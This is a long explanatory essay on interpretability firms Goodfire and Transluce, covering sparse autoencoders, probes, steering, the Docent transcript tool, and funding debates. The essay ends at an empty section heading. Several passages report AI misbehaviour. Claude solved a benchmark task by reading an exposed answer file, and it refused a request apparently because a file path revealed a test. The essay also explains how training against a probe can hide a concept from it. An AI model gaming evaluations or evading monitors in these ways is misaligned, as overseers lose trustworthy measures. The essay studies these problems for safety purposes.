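# Interpretability companies and the case for making AI safer through tools that industry buys

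## What do interpretability companies sell, and why would selling it make AI safer?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Since 2024, several organisations have tried to turn this research into tools that other companies will use. Goodfire, a venture-funded company in San Francisco, sells such tools. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, shares most of its tools openly and takes some contracts. Both are betting that safer practices will spread through the AI industry if interpretability tools are good enough that companies want to use them.

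The bet starts from the way companies make AI models. Suppose a retailer puts a language model on its website to answer customers. The model can look up orders, but it must never reveal a customer's home address to anyone else. In a conventional program, an engineer could find the lines of code that fetch addresses and check what guards them. The language model has no such lines. Its code is a fairly short recipe for multiplying and adding numbers, and it is much the same whether or not the model leaks addresses. The difference lies in the parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network, which an automatic training process adjusted over enormous amounts of text. A modern model has trillions of parameters, according to a layman's guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which describes such models as "grown, not built". Nobody wrote a rule about addresses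 into the parameters, so an engineer can't find one there to check.

The retailer can still usefully test the model from outside by asking for addresses in ten thousand different ways and counting the failures. But the test covers only the requests somebody thought to send, which may not include one from a caller claiming in Portuguese to be a lost courier.

### What the tools measure and change

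For each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a message, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each stage of its calculation. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ from one message to the next. A message that contains an address produces different activations from one that does not, and every tool described below uses such differences.

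Researchers first hoped that each of these numbers, or "neurons", would stand for one thing, such as addresses. Instead, they found that neurons represent concepts in overlapping combinations. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This lets a network represent more concepts, because a thousand neurons could mark only a thousand concepts individually but can form 499,500 pairs. Researchers call this overlap superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as the deepest obstacle the field faces, since a single neuron rarely corresponds to one idea that a person would recognise.

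The useful unit is therefore the feature, a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "this text contains a home address". The activations for one token form a vector *h* with thousands of entries. A feature is a direction in that vector's space, and the extent of *h* along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding features that nobody has labelled in advance. Engineers run the model over a large body of text and record its activations. They then train the SAE to rewrite each *h* as a list of feature strengths *f*, and to rebuild *h* from that list. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the list is much longer than *h* itself, whereas a traditional autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. A penalty stops the SAE from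 simply copying *h* across. In its basic form, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The squared term grows when the rebuilt vector misses the original, and the sum grows with every feature in use. Training thus drives most of the strengths to zero, and each *h* comes out as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands.

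The SAE doesn't label its features. A person or another language model has to read the texts that activate feature number 20,417 most strongly, notice that they all contain addresses, and write the label. These labels can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers who thought they had found a feature for "God" learned that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection at all. An SAE may also split one concept across several features or merge related concepts into one, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. For the retailer, that could mean one feature for British postcodes, another for American street numbers, and none for addresses described in words, such as "the blue house opposite the church".

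Building an SAE for a large model also takes serious engineering. For a first pass over Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large model whose developer has published its parameters, Goodfire recorded activations at a single layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Few retailers would attempt this themselves, which is one reason they might pay a specialist.

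A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. An engineer collects, say, a thousand messages that contain a home address and a thousand that do not, records the activations for both, and fits a direction *w* and a threshold. When *w · h* exceeds the threshold, the system flags the message. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) credits these linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the feature strengths *f* instead of *h*. Either kind can show the retailer that its model's internal state carries information about an address, but not why the model is about to write the address out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore counts probes as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations. Mechanistic interpretability,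 the more ambitious branch of the field, tries to identify the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, and tests each guess by altering those parts and observing what changes.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs, without retraining. A user of Transluce's first tools described an example in a comment under the lab's founding letter. A Llama model, one of Meta's openly published models, answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The tool showed active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model gave the correct answer, two. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the procedure. Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024), the company's first funding announcement, compared such control to "brain surgery". But if the retailer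 lowered the address feature while the model drafted its replies, the model might no longer be able to confirm a delivery address to the person who lives there.

These tools compete with LLM judges, which are language models that grade or monitor another model's output without looking inside it. The retailer could ask a second model whether each draft reply contains a home address. This is easy to set up but requires an extra model run for every reply. The Japanese e-commerce group Rakuten faced roughly this choice. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect personal data for Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, the seller, says they cost 15 to 500 times less than LLM judges of comparable performance. Researchers dispute how often SAEs beat simpler methods. The two approaches also overlap, since Goodfire has used an LLM judge to score how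 well its steering works.

### Goodfire and Transluce

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. It relies on venture capital and raised $7 million in August 2024. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that it raised $50 million within a year of its founding, in a round that included the AI developer Anthropic. It later raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced that round, describes a platform for examining, correcting and monitoring models. The company uses the platform in joint projects with customers, including scientific institutions that want to find out what a biological model has learned from its data. The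 platform also supports intentional design, Goodfire's term for using interpretability to guide what a model learns in training.

Transluce launched in October 2024 as a nonprofit. In a funding appeal from about December 2025, it sought $11 million for the year and said that philanthropy was the base of its funding, with earned revenue supplying about 20%. Its most widely used product, Docent, analyses transcripts of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) have done, so it is strictly a tool for studying outputs. Transluce's Monitor, which displays a model's internal computations and lets users alter them, is interpretability in the narrow sense.

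| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Founded 2024 | Launched October 2024 |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
| Main source of money | Venture capital | Philanthropy, with about a fifth earned (late 2025) |
| Main tools | Platform for examining, editing and monitoring models | Docent (agent transcripts), Monitor (model internals) |
| Users and partners include | Rakuten, Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR |

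### Three routes to impact

An interpretability organisation can affect AI safety by selling a product, giving a tool away, or examining a model at the request of its developer or a government. Its legal form does not determine which of these it does, since Goodfire and Transluce have different legal forms and each does some of all three.

When an organisation sells a product, the customer chooses the problem. Examples are Goodfire's work for Rakuten and the special deployments of Docent that Transluce offers to enterprise buyers with sensitive data. A purchase is decent evidence that the tool is useful to the buyer, who could have spent the money on something else, but not that it reduces dangers the buyer does not bear. Rakuten will pay to stop address leaks because leaks lose it customers and perhaps lead to fines. It has much less reason to pay to find out whether a model deceives its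 own developer.

A free tool can reach people who would never buy one, and critics can inspect it. Goodfire has published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Transluce reports more than 12,000 downloads of its automatic descriptions of neurons. But downloads are weak evidence of use because they are free, and someone other than the users has to pay for the tool's upkeep.

Examining a model can make AI safer without a mass market, because a single finding may change an important system. Outside researchers sometimes do this through embedded assessments, working inside an AI developer with access to its internal models and data. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce and two other organisations that evaluate AI models, METR and Apollo Research. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models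 during training runs, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's existing alignment evaluations, which test whether models act as intended. The benefit of such work depends on how much the developer lets the examiners see and say, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the agreements on that ground.

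### Five links between a sale and a safer system

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work leads to the result it wants. For tools that industry buys, the theory has five steps. Someone provides money, the money produces a working tool, industry adopts the tool, developers change their practice because of it, and risk falls. Any step can succeed while the next one fails, so early success is fairly weak evidence that risk will fall. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The 70% is only an illustration, and a long shot may still deserve funding when the stakes are high.

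The organisation needs enough money, for long enough, on terms that leave room for safety work. Shutting down for lack of funds would obviously break this link. The link would also break, less obviously, if customers paid only for work with no bearing on safety or if a new owner had other plans. A change of owner is a real possibility for Goodfire, the subject of The Information's November 2026 article *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

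A working tool must do what its maker claims on inputs unlike those it was built on, and do it better or more cheaply than whatever the customer would otherwise use. The retailer could check this in an afternoon by running the probe, an LLM judge and a plain search for postcodes on the same thousand real messages. If the postcode search caught as many leaks with as few false alarms, the link would fail even if the probe were good science.

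Adoption means that the companies whose models carry the risk use the tool in their ordinary work. Pilots that customers do not renew, or a user base made up entirely of other researchers, would be evidence against it. Probes, SAEs and steering also need access to a model's activations, which a retailer that rents a closed model over the internet normally never receives. The retailer can use the tools on a model with published parameters, or hope that the closed model's developer uses them. A reader raised this problem under Transluce's founding letter, asking how its methods would work on models such as GPT-4o. Sales to companies that only run models could therefore grow for years without reaching the few developers that build the most capable ones.

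Changed practice is harder to see from outside. It means that the developer does something it would not have done without the tool, such as retraining a model or holding back a release. If the retailer's probe flags forty leaks a week and the staff log them but carry on as before, the retailer has adopted a working tool without changing its practice. Transluce warns in its funding appeal that most forms of failure would look like moderate success, such as good tools that attract users without fundamentally changing how people understand AI systems. Its claim that Docent was part of the safety analysis before Anthropic released Claude 4 is evidence of adoption, but showing changed practice would require knowing what Anthropic did differently as a result.

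Even if interpretability tools change what developers do, they may not lower risk. For example, a developer might train a model with a penalty whenever a probe fires. Astral Codex Ten explains that this can backfire because, if the concept the probe detects helps the model earn reward, training may shift it to a different direction, where the probe misses it. The model's behaviour would then stay the same. Better tools could also bring riskier systems into use sooner by making models more capable or their owners more confident.

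Some harms are also easier to measure than others. The retailer can count address leaks and watch the number fall. Deng's announcement described Goodfire's aim as mitigating catastrophic risks, which cannot be tracked that way, so the evidence would have to be indirect. If outside assessors found as much concealed misbehaviour in models whose developers use the tools as in comparable models whose developers do not, the last link would seem to fail. The evidence against it would be stronger still if a developer released a model because a probe found no problem, and the model then did what the probe was supposed to catch.

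## Why did Goodfire's founders choose a company rather than a nonprofit?

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, explained his reasons before the company existed, in a December 2023 post titled *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) He published it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. He left the company in 2023 because he feared a catastrophe from AI, and he planned to start an organisation in 2024.

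The post gives only Ho's view, and his co-founders may have had other reasons. Tom McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, and Dan Balsam was RippleMatch's founding engineer.

### Ho's case for a company

Ho thought companies could add something to nonprofits and regulation, though he didn't think they were inherently better. His first reason was money. A nonprofit can grow only as fast as its donors allow. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and expect a few large successes to pay for many failures, so a promising company can draw on far more money than safety donors have, and grow faster. Ho also acknowledged that any one venture-backed company will probably fail.

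His second premise was that companies attract different people, who are also eager to work on the problem. He offered little evidence for this beyond his own example.

The third reason was demand. Ho guessed that businesses would come to spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, as he thought they did in finance and cybersecurity. At 5%, every $100 billion spent on AI would mean $5 billion of demand. Most of those customers would want help with ordinary failures, so a startup would have to begin there. Ho expected this to put it in a good position to tackle long-term risks later.

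The safety case rests on that last step, and Ho didn't spell out how it would work. A firm that builds an address probe for a retailer learns to run probes efficiently on live traffic, which would plausibly help it run a probe for deception. But it trained the address probe on a thousand labelled messages, whereas developers have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving them, and selling address probes doesn't produce more.

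Ho listed eleven business ideas, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), compliance audits and security agents. Interpretability software was tenth. He imagined downloadable packages, probably open source, with paid support for large companies. The buyers would be researchers and firms that had to explain their models' outputs, perhaps because a regulator required it. He thought it was "quite early" for the field. He also believed the leading AI developers were then interested in buying red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling, which suggests he didn't yet see them as customers for interpretability.

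He was also concerned that a for-profit has to align its mission with its incentives, and he thought the best safeguard was to earn money in a way that served the mission. He wrote that it is hard to advance safety without making AI more capable, more usable or easier to deploy, and he preferred advancing both safety and capabilities to advancing capabilities alone. On governance, he favoured a public benefit corporation. He conceded that a stronger structure might be preferable, but thought the "recent OpenAI debacle", presumably the board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman a month earlier, would make investors wary of anything unusual. He saw little benefit in deterring them when the organisation itself posed little catastrophic risk.

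### Would the product absorb the researchers?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied in the comments that Apollo had weighed the same choice. He described a firm that builds a product only to subsidise safety research. When the two compete for staff, the firm moves its best people to the product, because it would close without it. He thought the incentives towards profit, which include investors, growth and status, were much more tangible than the incentives towards safety.

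Hobbhahn's other example was a firm that wants to test the most advanced models because they are the most dangerous. It discovers that only a handful of developers make them, while many businesses with weaker models would pay well for tests of their own applications. The firm can easily justify taking that work as a way to fund its mission. But some investors then join for the product, and some employees want only to ship things, which makes it harder for the firm to turn back. Hobbhahn concluded that profitable safety work was possible but hard, and that founders should take money only from funders who understood and shared the real mission. A reply, apparently Ho's, agreed that the business model was critical and that culture and investors mattered too.

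Another commenter objected that Hobbhahn had shown only that people do better alignment work when they needn't worry about profits. That helps only if someone else pays for the work, and donors were turning away good projects at the time. The objection is fair, since a company of 200 people with a tenth of them on safety research has as many safety researchers as a nonprofit of 20, and more than a nonprofit that fails to find funding. But this assumes that the company keeps a tenth of its staff on safety, which Hobbhahn doubted.

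His worry is more serious in interpretability than in most fields because so few people can do the work. In Goodfire's July 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If a company hired thirty of them and gradually moved them onto customer projects, the field would lose at least a fifth of its full-time researchers.

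### The debate after 2023

In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (May 2024), the consultancy AE Studio and a co-author who posts as Vaniver made a broader version of Ho's argument. They thanked Ho for his feedback, so their agreement isn't independent support.

The founders also argued that a startup can get feedback that alignment researchers often lack. Alignment as a whole is so large a problem that researchers often can't tell whether they are making progress, but a startup can take a smaller piece and let customers judge the result. In a footnote, the founders conceded that this feedback is only indirectly tied to the company's true goal, because it reflects what society believes rather than what is true. This matters little for address leaks, which customers notice, but a great deal for a model that behaves well only while its developer is testing it.

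They rejected the objection that safety startups would speed up AI itself, arguing that a few startups would make a negligible difference because capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by orders of magnitude. They also cited their survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. One co-author guessed in the comments that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety.

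The survey measures what researchers find acceptable, not how large the side effects are. The 5% and the halving are guesses. Vaniver disclosed that he and his husband held a stake in OpenAI and other AI startups, and said he would happily lose it all to still be alive in a few decades. The argument from small numbers also gets weaker as a startup succeeds, because a firm's effect on the pace of AI is no longer negligible once its methods change how the largest developers train their models.

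Two years later, *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026), a post written mainly by Carol with the funding platform Manifund, offered founders a test. It notes that a company gets paid only for excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from people who don't pay, so founders should ask who benefits from their work and whether any of them can pay. For Goodfire, the answer is mixed. A retailer can pay for a leak detector, but everyone benefits if a powerful model turns out to be honest, and nobody can bill them all. The model's developer is the closest thing to a customer for that benefit, and it bears only part of the harm if things go wrong.

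Carol's arguments for starting a company overlap with Ho's on money and talent. She added that customers respond within days while donors take three to twelve months, that a small group of trusted grantmakers can't judge a hundred times more projects, and that successful founders can fund the next generation. She rejected the idea that profit proves a company is doing good, and thought public benefit corporation status only somewhat shields a company from investors.

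Donors who deduct their gifts at a 37% tax rate can give a nonprofit 59% more for the same cost to themselves, since 1/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59. Carol argued that an extra 10% chance of becoming ten times larger would be worth more. In expectation it would, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, a gain of 90%. But this assumes that the larger organisation does as much good per dollar as the small one. If growth halved the good done per dollar, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is less than the nonprofit's 1.59.

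A commenter who works at the grantmaker Longview thought that growth would usually come at the expense of doing good. He argued that a few companies make most of the profits and a few projects probably do much of the good. Reaching the top in either usually takes an obsession, and a founder can't be obsessed with both. The most profitable choices will rarely be the ones that do the most good, so he expected most companies to excel at one and be mediocre at the other. He added that an organisation that does a lot of good but makes little money might as well have been a nonprofit. He also expected philanthropic funding to become much more plentiful, which would remove one of the main reasons to seek investors.

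Carol's collaborator at Manifund replied that donors often stall while each waits for another to fund a project, whereas investors compete to get in. Carol doubted that more money would speed grantmakers up, since she suspected they hold back mainly to avoid funding harmful or poor projects. Neither reply really answers the point about obsession. Goodfire's best available answer is that its largest potential customers include the developers of the most powerful models, in which case profit and safety might stay aligned for longer than usual.

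### How Goodfire has described its purpose

Companies describe themselves differently to different audiences, so a missing phrase is much weaker evidence of drift than a missing project. Still, the changes in wording are easy to date.

Goodfire made both halves of Ho's argument in Deng's August 2024 seed announcement. It opened with a problem that businesses already had, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. It mentioned the aim of mitigating catastrophic risks only in the closing paragraph, which described the company.

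By March 2025 that phrase no longer appeared on Goodfire's *About Us* page. There, the company compared AI to fire, capable of "devastating harm and immense benefit", and promised a safe transition to a world with AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It gave its mission as understanding and designing "superintelligent AI". Goodfire still addressed long-term risk, but had added design and "a new era of scientific progress". The page still opened with this text in September 2025.

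Ho's July 2025 essay put safety first among the uses for interpretability, listing alignment and auditing ahead of debugging, editing and scientific discovery. He wanted tests for sycophancy (flattering users), scheming, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. His main example was the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Ho argued that interpretability tools might have let them find the cause. He agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. But he wrote that success was "not guaranteed" and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour researchers could ever explain.

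When Goodfire announced its third funding round in February 2026, it presented two main uses for its platform, intentional design and scientific discovery. Auditing no longer had its own heading, and monitoring became part of intentional design. Alignment now came after the products and the basic research, as the purpose they all served. Goodfire described its mission there as being able to fix models and specify their behaviour precisely, in ways that hold up in new situations. It argued that work for customers would provide "empirical feedback" on that problem.

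The press release from the same day described Goodfire's mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI" (reproduced in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*, 2026). It also listed Goodfire among the "neolabs", companies looking for breakthroughs in training that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. In 2023 Ho had imagined selling software to people who study models, but Goodfire was now offering to help make models.

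Goodfire used the same mission sentence on its About page in May 2026. The page's text doesn't mention catastrophic risk, superintelligence, or the company's status as a public benefit corporation. The last omission probably means little, because the February press release mentions that status.

Over the two years, Goodfire added science and training, dropped the language of catastrophe, and moved alignment from the first use of its tools to the general aim behind them. None of Ho's eleven ideas was about scientific discovery. A sympathetic reader could say that the company had found a better way to the same end, since an engineer who can specify what a model learns has solved much of alignment. Hobbhahn's account fits the wording just as well. The wording also counts a little against Ho's third premise, that a firm would start with ordinary problems and turn to long-term risks as it grew,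 because Goodfire's public language moved the other way until at least May 2026. Its November 2026 agreement to analyse OpenAI's models during training gives the premise some support.

### What the money shows

Ho's first premise has held up best. Goodfire raised $207 million in just under eighteen months, with rounds of $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 (Menlo Ventures, *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, 2025) and $150 million in February 2026. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first round, Menlo the second and B Capital the third, which also brought in Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic's investment in the second round creates a possible conflict of interest when Goodfire assesses AI developers.

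Safety nonprofits generally raised much less over the same period. METR received about $17 million from a group of donors in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Donors committed over $30 million to FAR.AI, a safety research lab, during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists grants to the research group of about $34.6 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving between April 2025 and October 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, missed a $6 million target in 2025. Two donors then gave it $12.9 million within weeks, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

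| Organisation | Form | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | $207M invested | August 2024 to February 2026 |
| METR | Nonprofit | About $17M granted | October 2024 |
| METR | Nonprofit | About $71M committed | Six months, reported September 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Over $30M committed | 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | About $34.6M granted by one foundation | April 2025 to October 2026 |
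| MIRI | Nonprofit | Under $6M, then $12.9M | 2025 fundraiser, then early 2026 |

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR received commitments of around $71 million over six months. That is a rate of about $142 million a year, compared with about $138 million a year for Goodfire across its three rounds. The comparison favors METR because it uses METR's best half-year, and donors may pay out commitments slowly. Even so, a safety nonprofit in 2026 could raise money about as fast as a highly valued startup, which would have been hard to believe when Ho wrote his post.

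The comparison also makes venture capital look better than it is, because it leaves out startups that never found investors. Ho was unusually well placed to raise money. The investment firm Work-Bench notes in *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* that it had known him for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch. A researcher with the same idea but no such history might well have done better with a foundation.

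METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organization's problem is now finding people. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. If talent is the scarcer resource, Ho's second premise matters more than his first, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Goodfire has hired well. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI interpretability researcher, praised the company in its seed announcement and had joined it by February 2026. But he and McGrath were already in the field, so they aren't part of the new pool of people Ho had in mind. Balsam, who came from a recruiting startup, and the engineers Goodfire has hired from companies such as Palantir fit his prediction better.

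Donations and investment also come with different conditions. METR, a nonprofit, says in *Why donate?* that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. That protects its independence, but it also rules out part of the new wealth that Carol expects to pay for much of AI safety. Goodfire's investors bought shares and want them to rise in value. If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, investors in the third round bought 12% of the company and will triple their money only if Goodfire becomes worth about $3.75 billion, or more if it issues further shares. None of the three funding announcements states the company's revenue, so it isn't clear how much of the valuation current sales support.

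Investors make a lot of money from a startup only if it lists on the stock market or a larger company buys it. One commenter on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argued that if very powerful AI was only a few years away, a sale to a leading AI developer desperate for alignment expertise was more likely than a listing, and that a firm hoping for such a sale has reason not to publish everything its researchers discover. According to The Information, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. At that price, investors in Goodfire's third round would roughly quadruple their money, and OpenAI would own tools that its competitors might otherwise have bought.

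## Why did Transluce become a nonprofit that shares its tools?

Transluce has no shareholders, so no investor is waiting for a larger company to buy it. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who had already founded two nonprofits, launched the lab in October 2024. They wanted outsiders to be able to check AI developers' work, and they gave their reasons in an open letter.

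### The founders' letter

In their letter for Transluce, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that developers have a conflict of interest and so can't be the main judges of their own models' safety. A developer that has spent heavily on a model loses money if it finds a reason not to release it. They wrote that how people decide whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation", and that the tools for inspecting models should embody practices that the public has agreed on.

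The tools had to be open so that outside experts could examine, criticise and use them. The founders also wanted AI systems to do most of the work of studying other AI systems, because no team of people can read all of a model's activations or try every prompt.

Transluce planned to release its tools' code and use the tools on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so that anyone could check the results. Once outsiders had vetted the methods, Transluce would work with leading AI developers and governments to bring their internal assessments up to the same level. Its eventual goal was an industry standard for trustworthy AI.

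Transluce's plan depends little on sales. Developers would adopt a method because it had become the accepted way to check a model, much as companies follow accounting rules they didn't write. Openness matters more for Transluce than for Goodfire, since rival developers are unlikely to agree on a standard if only one company can see how it works.

A commenter under the letter pointed out a drawback of openness, which is that people will "Goodhart" any metric they get hold of. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. A developer with its own copy of a test could retrain a model, rerun the test fifty times and report only the last result. If Transluce instead ran its tests as a service, it would know how many attempts the developer had needed to pass. The problem is serious for a fixed test with known questions, but less so for a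 tool that lets users search for anything, because there is no single target to train against. Transluce could also publish a method while keeping some test questions private.

Transluce made the financial case for being a nonprofit later, in its funding appeal. It said that donations pay for public service work even when commercial incentives favor other work, and give the lab time to grow its earned revenue into "a sustainable business". Transluce asked donors to fund work that customers wouldn't, whereas Ho expected ordinary customers to lead Goodfire towards long-term safety work eventually.

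### Neuron descriptions and Monitor

Some of Transluce's first tools read activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. For each neuron, they collected the passages of chat and web text that activated it most strongly. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages and proposed a description, then tried again with varied prompts until it had 25 candidates. A second model used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to every token in passages the first model hadn't seen. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the neuron's real activations.

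One neuron in the model's last layer responded to passages in English, Russian and Italian with no obvious common subject. One proposed explanation, that it detected technical information or official documents, scored 0.01. Another, that it detected word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote. The comparison probably favours the automatic descriptions, since the researchers selected them with the same kind of score. The test passages were also mostly ones that drew each neuron's strongest responses. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that neurons sometimes influence a model's behaviour at more ordinary levels of activation, which their descriptions might miss.

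The price was low, at about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. A person spending five minutes on each neuron would need about 38,000 hours.

When a user gives the model a prompt, Monitor uses these descriptions to show which neurons were active, grouped by what they seem to represent. The user can then strengthen or suppress a whole group. Grouping helps with superposition, because a cluster of neurons with similar descriptions is better evidence that an idea is active than any single neuron is. The user who corrected Llama's count of the letters in "berry" worked this way, and noted that the fix resembled one for models that rank 9.11 above 9.8.

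The launch tools also covered two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but outsiders had no access to their activations and could study only their behaviour.

### Docent reads what agents write

In March 2025, Transluce released a preview of Docent, which needs no activations. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem it addresses. Running each task in a 100-task benchmark (a standard test) ten times produces millions of tokens of transcripts, and hardly anyone reads them. Researchers look at the final score and guess why the agent failed.

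Docent uses language models to summarise each run, search every transcript for a pattern the user describes in plain English, and sort the matches into groups. To test a suspected cause, a user can return to a saved point in the run, change what the agent saw or wrote, and let the agent continue.

The researchers tried this on InterCode, a set of beginner-level hacking puzzles. GPT-4o had attempted each of 79 tasks five times and succeeded 68.6% of the time. Docent's grouping of the failures showed that the agent kept trying to use software that wasn't installed. When the researchers installed it and turned on internet access, the success rate rose to 78%. GPT-4o still failed eleven tasks every time. Four of those turned out to be broken, and GPT-4o solved five of the other seven after the researchers gave it hints or made small edits to its work.

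They also looked at AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. In one run, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after seeing an error message with a file path containing "benchmark/harmful_tools". When the researchers removed that text and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused.

Both flaws would make a model look safer than it is. The missing software hid some of GPT-4o's hacking skill, and the file path may have triggered a refusal that a real user wouldn't have met. Docent also revealed an error that made a model look more capable at hacking than it was. Claude had solved a task on Cybench, a harder hacking benchmark, by reading the answer in an exposed file, and it failed ten times out of ten once the researchers removed the answer. The AgentHarm case is a single transcript, but a developer that uses benchmark scores to decide whether a model is safe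 to release needs to know about errors like these.

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Transluce has since added tools that turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions that an LLM judge can apply consistently. Docent is therefore largely a well-organised system of LLM judges, and Goodfire says its probes can replace such judges at a fraction of the cost.

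Docent also shares their main weakness, which is that an agent can write one thing while its activations point to another. In their letter, the founders hoped that users would one day search for cases where features related to deception were active inside a model but absent from its output. Docent can't do that alone. Its developers were working on adding information from model internals in March 2025, but the front page of Docent's documentation describes it as a tool for studying agents' transcripts, long reasoning traces and training runs.

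### What the shift suggests about demand

By November 2026, Docent was the only tool under "Products" in the menu of Transluce's *Research* page. The simplest explanation is that customers have their own agents' transcripts even when they rent a closed model.

Docent also speeds up transcript analysis, which people already had to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, generates thousands of transcripts during its evaluations, each of which can be dozens of pages long. Its researchers wrote in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that average pass rates can hide important details when used alone. AISI has built its own open-source tool for analyzing transcripts, which it presents in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. AISI's decision to build the tool suggests that the need is real, but a free tool also makes it harder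 for Transluce to charge for a similar one.

There is less evidence that anyone turned Monitor down. Transluce offered it as a public tool, so users never had to decide whether to pay for it. Agents were also spreading quickly in 2025, which would have increased demand for Docent anyway.

Transluce also still studies activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained assistants that turn another model's activations into a short list of readable concepts and use that list to answer questions. Transluce says these assistants can reveal things a model hides or fails to report, such as a secret hint it has received. Its published example of a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) comes from the same small Llama model it labelled in 2024, so the method's value on the largest models is still unclear.

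Docent's popularity is evidence that AI developers want help understanding what their agents do, but not that they want interpretability in the narrow sense of studying a model's activations. Because Docent, Transluce's best-known product, analyzes transcripts, the lab could succeed even if nobody ever found a practical use for activations.

### Two findings about OpenAI's models

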